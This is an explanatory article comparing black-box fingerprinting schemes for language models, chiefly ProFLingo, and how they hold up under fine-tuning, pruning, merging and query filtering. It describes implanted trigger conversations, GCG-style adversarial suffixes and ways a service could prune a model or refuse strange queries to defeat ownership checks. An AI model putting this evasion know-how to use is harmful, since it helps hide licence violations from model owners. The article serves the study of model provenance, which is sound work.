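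### How the fingerprint fades during fine-tuning

To see how quickly the fingerprint disappears, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b themselves. They used QLoRA, a variant of LoRA that compresses the original weights to save memory and trains small added matrices. They trained on OpenHermes-2.5, a large collection of synthetic examples for training assistants, for 30,000 steps of eight samples each, or 240,000 samples in all. They chose a high learning rate, which makes each step change the model more, and trained as many parts of each layer as they could. The model also learned to answer inside a template that the search for adversarial queries had not used.

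The TRR fell from 0.96 to 0.62 in the first 100 steps, or 800 samples, so 17 of the 48 queries that had worked at the start stopped working. The decline slowed after about 40,000 samples, and the lowest score in the run was 0.24. In the preprint, the TRR falls even faster at first, from 1.0 to 0.72 after 40 samples, but reaches the same low.

The lowest score during the run, 0.24, is well above the 0.04 of the highest-scoring unrelated model. The two figures are not strictly comparable, though, because the team scored these replies with an automatic keyword check, while people scored the unrelated models. The 0.24 may understate the target response rate that remained, since the team saved the model about 400 times and the lowest of 400 fluctuating scores will usually be below the typical level.

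The fine-tuning run was also small compared with the training some companies do. With a limit of 256 tokens per sample, the model was trained on at most about 61 million tokens, while CodeLlama was trained on roughly 8,000 times as many. The team also didn't train the model to resist ProFLingo's queries. The experiment therefore shows, for one model and one collection of data, that the fingerprint can survive fine-tuning by a determined hobbyist. Llama-2-7b-chat's target response rate, 0.18, is already below the lowest point of the curve.

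In the published paper, Jin and colleagues are confident that bypassing ProFLingo through fine-tuning would take a very large amount of data. In the preprint, they acknowledge the limit more openly, saying that fine-tuning can make the method ineffective and that no black-box scheme can withstand it in every case. Training on as much data as the original model received would amount to making a new model, and would also remove implanted triggers.

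Jin and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because a company with such resources could train its own model on public data and would have little reason to break a licence. Cursor's Composer 2 suggests otherwise. Its later training took about three times as much computing as training the Kimi base had. Cursor was licensed to use that base, but its choice shows that a company with the resources to retrain a model on that scale may still prefer to start from someone else's.

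## How ProFLingo compares with other fingerprinting schemes

The most direct comparison of ProFLingo with its rivals comes from *CTCC* (September 2025), which proposes a scheme of the same name. CTCC implants a trigger that spans two turns of a conversation. If a user first writes that they don't like drinking water and then that they drank three bottles of it today, the contradiction makes the model give a secret reply. The owner trains this into the original model with 2,000 conversations. In 500 of them the second message contradicts the first, and in another 500 it agrees, to teach the model not to react to the first message alone. The other 1,000 are ordinary.

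The paper compares CTCC with ProFLingo, Instructional Fingerprinting, and Chain & Hash, which it calls HashChain. The tests cover models changed by fine-tuning, quantization (storing each weight with fewer bits), pruning (removing some of the weights), and merging (combining the weights of several models into one). The table shows the share of queries that produced the expected answer on Llama-2-7b. For ProFLingo, this is the target response rate (TRR).

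| Change to the model or query | ProFLingo | Instructional Fingerprinting | Chain & Hash | CTCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 4-bit quantization | 90% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on ShareGPT (6,000 examples) | 74% | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| Fine-tuning on Dolly (15,000 examples) | 74% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca (52,000 examples) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 41% |
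| Random pruning, 10% / 20% | 32% / 24% | 38% / 0% | 60% / 30% | 97% / 91% |
| Taylor pruning, 10% / 20% | 2% / 2% | 50% / 0% | 90% / 70% | 100% / 65% |
| Deleting 5% / 10% of the query's characters | 26% / 12% | 95% / 75% | 82% / 68% | 91% / 80% |

ProFLingo survived fine-tuning much better than the two older implanted schemes. Its perfect score after training on Alpaca may be partly because its search already used a template from the Alpaca project. The zeros for the other schemes also call for caution, because the experimenters implanted every mark with LoRA, which they acknowledge may partly explain the failures of Instructional Fingerprinting. CTCC scored 41% after the Alpaca training when implanted with LoRA, but 100% when implanted by retraining all the weights.

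Pruning did the most damage to ProFLingo. Taylor pruning removes the weights that a gradient-based estimate ranks as least important. Removing 10% of them left ProFLingo with a score of 2%, although the model had changed little. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose only from 48 to 53 on a standard collection of English.

### What the percentages mean for detection

The schemes need different numbers of matches to establish a model's origin, so a higher percentage in the table does not always mean better detection. Chain & Hash needs two correct answers out of ten, so its 30% after heavy random pruning is enough, but its 0% after fine-tuning is a failure. For ProFLingo, the relevant comparison is with unrelated models, none of which scored above 4% in Jin and colleagues' tests, so 24% after random pruning is still a strong match, but 2% after Taylor pruning is not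 a match.

Deleting characters at random also leaves ProFLingo's score, at 26% or 12%, above those of the unrelated models. *EverTracer* reports the same fragility, but it shares authors with the CTCC paper, so it isn't independent confirmation. A service that deleted one character in twenty would also damage its customers' messages, and the CTCC paper doesn't measure how much this would worsen ordinary answers.

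Merging looks like ProFLingo's greatest strength. The experimenters merged Llama-2 with WizardMath-7B, a model for mathematics. The simplest of their four methods, task arithmetic, adds up the changes that each model has made to a common starting point:

θ = θ₀ + γ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + γ₂(θ₂ − θ₀)

Here θ₀, θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of Llama-2, the copy whose fingerprint the owner wants to find, and WizardMath, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the shares given to θ₁ and θ₂. ProFLingo scored 88% with equal shares and 52% with 90% WizardMath, where all three implanted schemes scored zero.

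This comparison favours ProFLingo because the merging partner, WizardMath, already carried ProFLingo's fingerprint but had never contained the implanted marks. *SRAF* lists WizardMath as a derivative of Llama 2 and reports a ProFLingo score of 0.42 on it without any merging. ProFLingo doesn't alter the original model, so θ₁ equals θ₀, the first bracket is zero, and the merged model is Llama 2 plus part of WizardMath's fine-tuning. The shared ancestry may also explain why ProFLingo scored exactly 64% under another merging method, TIES, regardless of the models' shares. This helps an owner who wants to find every descendant of Llama 2, but it doesn't show that the fingerprint would survive a merge with a model from another family.

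Raising the temperature, which makes a model pick less probable words more often, lowered ProFLingo's score from 100% at 0.7 to 68% at 1.5 but did not change the implanted schemes' scores. This is because the implanted schemes' training makes the secret reply overwhelmingly probable, whereas ProFLingo's search only has to make the target slightly more probable than the alternatives.

The researchers who ran the comparison were proposing a competing scheme, and they chose the tests. Their appendix defines the score for N queries without giving N. The Llama-2 percentages are consistent with a set of 50 queries, but most of the Mistral ones are consistent with a set of 26, in which a single query counts for nearly four percentage points. On Mistral, ProFLingo scored 92% before any change, 73% at 4-bit precision and between 65% and 77% after fine-tuning. They also call ProFLingo incompatible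 with Llama 3 without giving a reason. ProFLingo's search needs only a model's weights and a tokenizer that encodes text consistently. Llama 3 has both, so the problem may be in the code rather than the method.

Despite these weaknesses, ProFLingo doesn't reduce the original model's quality, because it leaves the weights unchanged. This was a small advantage in tests of schemes that implant fingerprints. Across 19 standard tasks, Instructional Fingerprinting lowered Llama-2's average score from 0.536 to 0.530, and Chain & Hash lowered it to 0.535. The largest average drop on any of the three models was 0.009, and some averages rose. ProFLingo's larger advantage is that an owner can use it on a model that is already public.

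### Queries that look like gibberish

A ProFLingo query begins with 32 unrelated word fragments, so it is more conspicuous than an implanted trigger, which can be an ordinary conversation. The CTCC paper measured the difference by computing the queries' perplexity with GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. ProFLingo's queries averaged 5,296 when built for Llama-2 and 5,718 when built for Mistral. Ordinary instructions from two public collections averaged 124 and 173, Chain & Hash's questions 168, CTCC's conversations 74, and the strange strings of Instructional Fingerprinting 245. When the perplexity was computed with Llama 3, a newer model, ProFLingo's averages rose above 11,000.

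*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) found that a service could refuse the random-looking queries used by another scheme, RoFL, with little loss to ordinary users. ProFLingo's queries look similarly random, and its threat model doesn't include a service that tries to detect them. A model owner couldn't get past such a service by generating more queries, because the new ones would look just as strange.

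### Other schemes that search for queries

Several other schemes also use the original model's weights to find unusual queries. The earliest is *TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, February 2024). It asks a model for a random string of digits and adds a suffix that makes the original model answer with a number chosen in advance, such as 314. It finds the suffix with GCG, the search method that ProFLingo also builds on. An unrelated model should be no more likely to give that number than any other, so with N digits the chance of an accidental match is about 1 in 10ᴺ, provided the suffix doesn't hint at the number.

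Gubri and colleagues needed a broader filter than ProFLingo's, which bars only the target's keyword, to keep their suffixes from hinting at the target answer. They exclude digits and 445 related words, including numerals in six languages. When they excluded only digits, one suffix contained "forty" and "XIII", and an unrelated model consistently answered with the target, 4713. The full filter lowered the rate of false matches for Llama-2-7B-chat from 3.8% to 0.13%.

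Jin and colleagues describe ProFLingo as, to the best of their knowledge, the first black-box fingerprinting technique for protecting language models as intellectual property. That claim holds only for detecting models fine-tuned from the original, which is ProFLingo's aim, because TRAP came out three months earlier. TRAP also needs only chat access to the suspect model and is also meant for enforcing licences and tracing leaks, but it tests whether the suspect is the original itself, perhaps with different settings.

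With four-digit targets, TRAP recognised its three original models from a single reply in at least 95% of cases. Suffixes that worked on the 7-billion-weight version of a chat model never drew the target from the 13-billion-weight version. ProFLingo is less precise, since its Llama-2-7b queries drew some target answers from Llama-2-13b. TRAP's precision is useful for establishing a model's identity, but a query that depends on such fine details may stop working once somebody retrains the model, which would make it less useful for detecting derived models.

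RoFL addresses this by including derived models in the search. According to *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, RoFL starts with a random string, takes the original model's reply to it as the target, and adjusts the string until the original and several models derived from it all give that reply. ProFLingo searches on the original alone, so the owner learns which queries survive fine-tuning only after the search. However, RoFL requires the owner to find or make some derived models first.

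#### Token preferences and a statistical threshold

LLMPrint, which Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, introduced, doesn't require the model to produce a particular sentence. Each query asks for a random word and adds a suffix that makes the original slightly prefer one token, w⁺, to another, w⁻. For each of 300 token pairs, the search minimises this loss:

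L = −log σ(z⁺ − z⁻) + α|z⁺ − z⁻| + β max(0, log Σ exp(zₖ) − z⁺)

The z values are the model's scores for possible first tokens, the sum runs over all tokens except the chosen pair, and σ maps a number into the range from 0 to 1. The first term rewards a preference for w⁺. The second keeps that preference small, so that the query stays near a boundary specific to this model. The third keeps other tokens from outscoring the pair. The method resembles IPGuard, the earlier method for image classifiers. Neil Gong is an author of both papers.

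The owner then checks how many of the 300 preferences a suspect model shares. To set the threshold, Hu and colleagues measure the same agreement for a group of unrelated models, take the mean, and add a chosen number of standard deviations. If unrelated models agreed on 55% of the pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points, a margin of three standard deviations would put the threshold at 64%. ProFLingo has no such rule, though the one Hu and colleagues use assumes that the scores of unrelated models follow a bell curve.

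LLMPrint was tested on five original models and 693 variants, 463 further trained and 230 quantized. Using text replies alone, it detected between 87% and 96% of the further-trained variants, depending on the original, and between 81% and 98% of the quantized ones. It wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of the variants of other models. This test was much larger than ProFLingo's, which used eight derived and eight unrelated models per original. However, the hundreds of variants unrelated to each original all came from the other four, so they represent few independent training runs.

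The same study tested TRAP on variants of Llama 3 and found that it wrongly flagged at least half of the unrelated ones. This figure is not directly comparable with TRAP's own results, which seem to contradict it, because Gubri and colleagues counted single replies that contained the target, while Hu and colleagues counted models that the whole test flagged, a number that also depends on the threshold. Hu and colleagues did not test ProFLingo.

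LLMPrint needs many more replies than ProFLingo. If a service returns only text, the owner must send each of the 300 queries 100 times to estimate which token the model tends to output, or 30,000 replies in total. If the service also returns the probabilities of the top 20 tokens, one reply per query is enough. Building LLMPrint's queries takes about 60 hours on one graphics processor, comparable to ProFLingo's 75 hours for 50 queries on different hardware.

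#### Searching across models and templates

SRAF combines several of these changes. It searches for text that works on both the original model and a related one, and in more than one template. It places the 64 searched tokens in the cells of a small table. Language models see many tables in training, so they assign odd fragments a higher probability there. In one test the queries had a perplexity of 474, far below ProFLingo's, though a person would still find the tables strange.

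On Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, searching on one model and one template gave a success rate of 0.14. Adding a related model raised it to 0.31, and adding both a pruned model and a second template raised it to 0.56. After Taylor pruning of 5%, the same additions raised the rate from 0.14 to 0.36 and then to 0.72. At 10% pruning, the best version reached only 0.14.

The 0.14 baseline for Vicuna comes from the simplest form of SRAF's own search, which the SRAF paper uses as a stand-in for TRAP, not from ProFLingo. The paper reports ProFLingo's scores separately in an appendix. ProFLingo's unmodified queries scored 0.52 on Vicuna, nearly as high as SRAF's best. They scored 0.20 on CodeLlama, above SRAF's best of 0.12, but did much worse on a Chinese version of Llama 2, where they scored 0.28 and SRAF's best was 0.60.

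The appendix also applies the wider search to ProFLingo. Adding a related, pruned model raised its Vicuna score from 0.52 to 0.68, adding extra templates raised it to 0.70, and adding both raised it to 0.84. On the Chinese model, adding both raised the score from 0.28 to 0.72. ProFLingo's original search already used two templates, so the gain from templates must come from different or additional ones, unless the baseline used only one. The paper doesn't specify which.

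A query that works on more related models may also work on more unrelated ones. For SRAF's own queries, the average rate on unrelated models rose from 0.3% with the simplest search to 3.5% with the combined one. The highest rate was 8%, on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which is only slightly below CodeLlama's 12%. The appendix gives no false-match or pruning results for the extended ProFLingo, so its higher scores on derived models don't yet show that it separates them better from unrelated ones. But including a pruned model in the search is the most promising remedy for ProFLingo's weakness under pruning, and it wouldn't require changing the original model.

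### Comparing ordinary replies

Another group of methods doesn't use target answers. These methods send the same fairly ordinary texts to the original and suspect models and compare the replies statistically. They need only chat access to both models, so a customer or regulator could use them without the owner's help. By contrast, ProFLingo needs someone with the original model's weights to build the queries.

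*SoK* (2025) introduced LeaFBench to compare fingerprinting methods on the same models. It contains 149 model instances, built from seven foundation models with 13 kinds of modification. These include fine-tuning and merging, as well as changes that don't change the weights, such as a different system prompt (the standing instructions a service gives its model).

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, used it to test ZeroPrint, which measures how a model's replies change when its input changes slightly. They take two code-completion tasks and make four variants of each by replacing words with similar ones. They send each of the ten texts 20 times and convert the inputs and replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. For each task, they then look for the matrix J that best predicts the changes in the replies, Δy, from the changes in the input, Δx:

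J = argmin Σ ‖Δy − JΔx‖² + α‖J‖²

The last term keeps the estimate stable, because four variants are very few for such a large matrix. The average of the two matrices is the model's fingerprint, and a high correlation between two models' fingerprints suggests that the models share an origin.

Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) later simplified the comparison in *SetPrint*. They swap neighbouring letters in the input and record how each model's replies shift. They then subtract the model's average shift, to remove changes it makes in response to any disturbance, and check whether the same swap moves both models' replies in the same direction. When they shuffled the swaps so that one model's no longer matched the other's, the method did no better than chance.

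ZeroPrint and SetPrint each use 200 replies per model. With at most 1% of unrelated pairs wrongly flagged, ZeroPrint detected 37% of related pairs and SetPrint detected 40%. TRAP, the only scheme in Shao and colleagues' comparison with optimised queries, detected 23%. REEF, which uses a model's internal activity, detected 63%.

| Scheme | Access to the original | Changes the original? | Strength | Weakness |
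|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProFLingo | Weights | No | Works after release; survives moderate fine-tuning | Conspicuous queries; fails after Taylor pruning |
| Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash, CTCC | Weights, before release | Yes | Unaffected by random word choice | Cannot protect a model released unmarked |
| TRAP | Weights | No | Precise test of identity | Not designed for derived models |
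| RoFL | Weights of the original and some derived models | No | Search favours queries that survive fine-tuning | Conspicuous queries |
| LLMPrint | Weights | No | Explicit threshold; tested on 693 variants | Up to 30,000 replies |
| SRAF | Weights of the original and a related model | No | Lower perplexity; better results after light pruning | More false matches |
| ZeroPrint, SetPrint | Replies only | No | Usable without the owner's help | Miss most related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate |

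Neither Shao and colleagues nor Han and colleagues tested ProFLingo on LeaFBench, and TRAP is a poor substitute for ProFLingo because it looks for exact identity. REEF did well in its developers' own tests but missed more than a third of related pairs on LeaFBench at the strict setting, which gives some idea of how demanding the benchmark is. ProFLingo's clean separation of derived from unrelated models also comes from its developers' own tests, which used far fewer models and less varied changes than LeaFBench.
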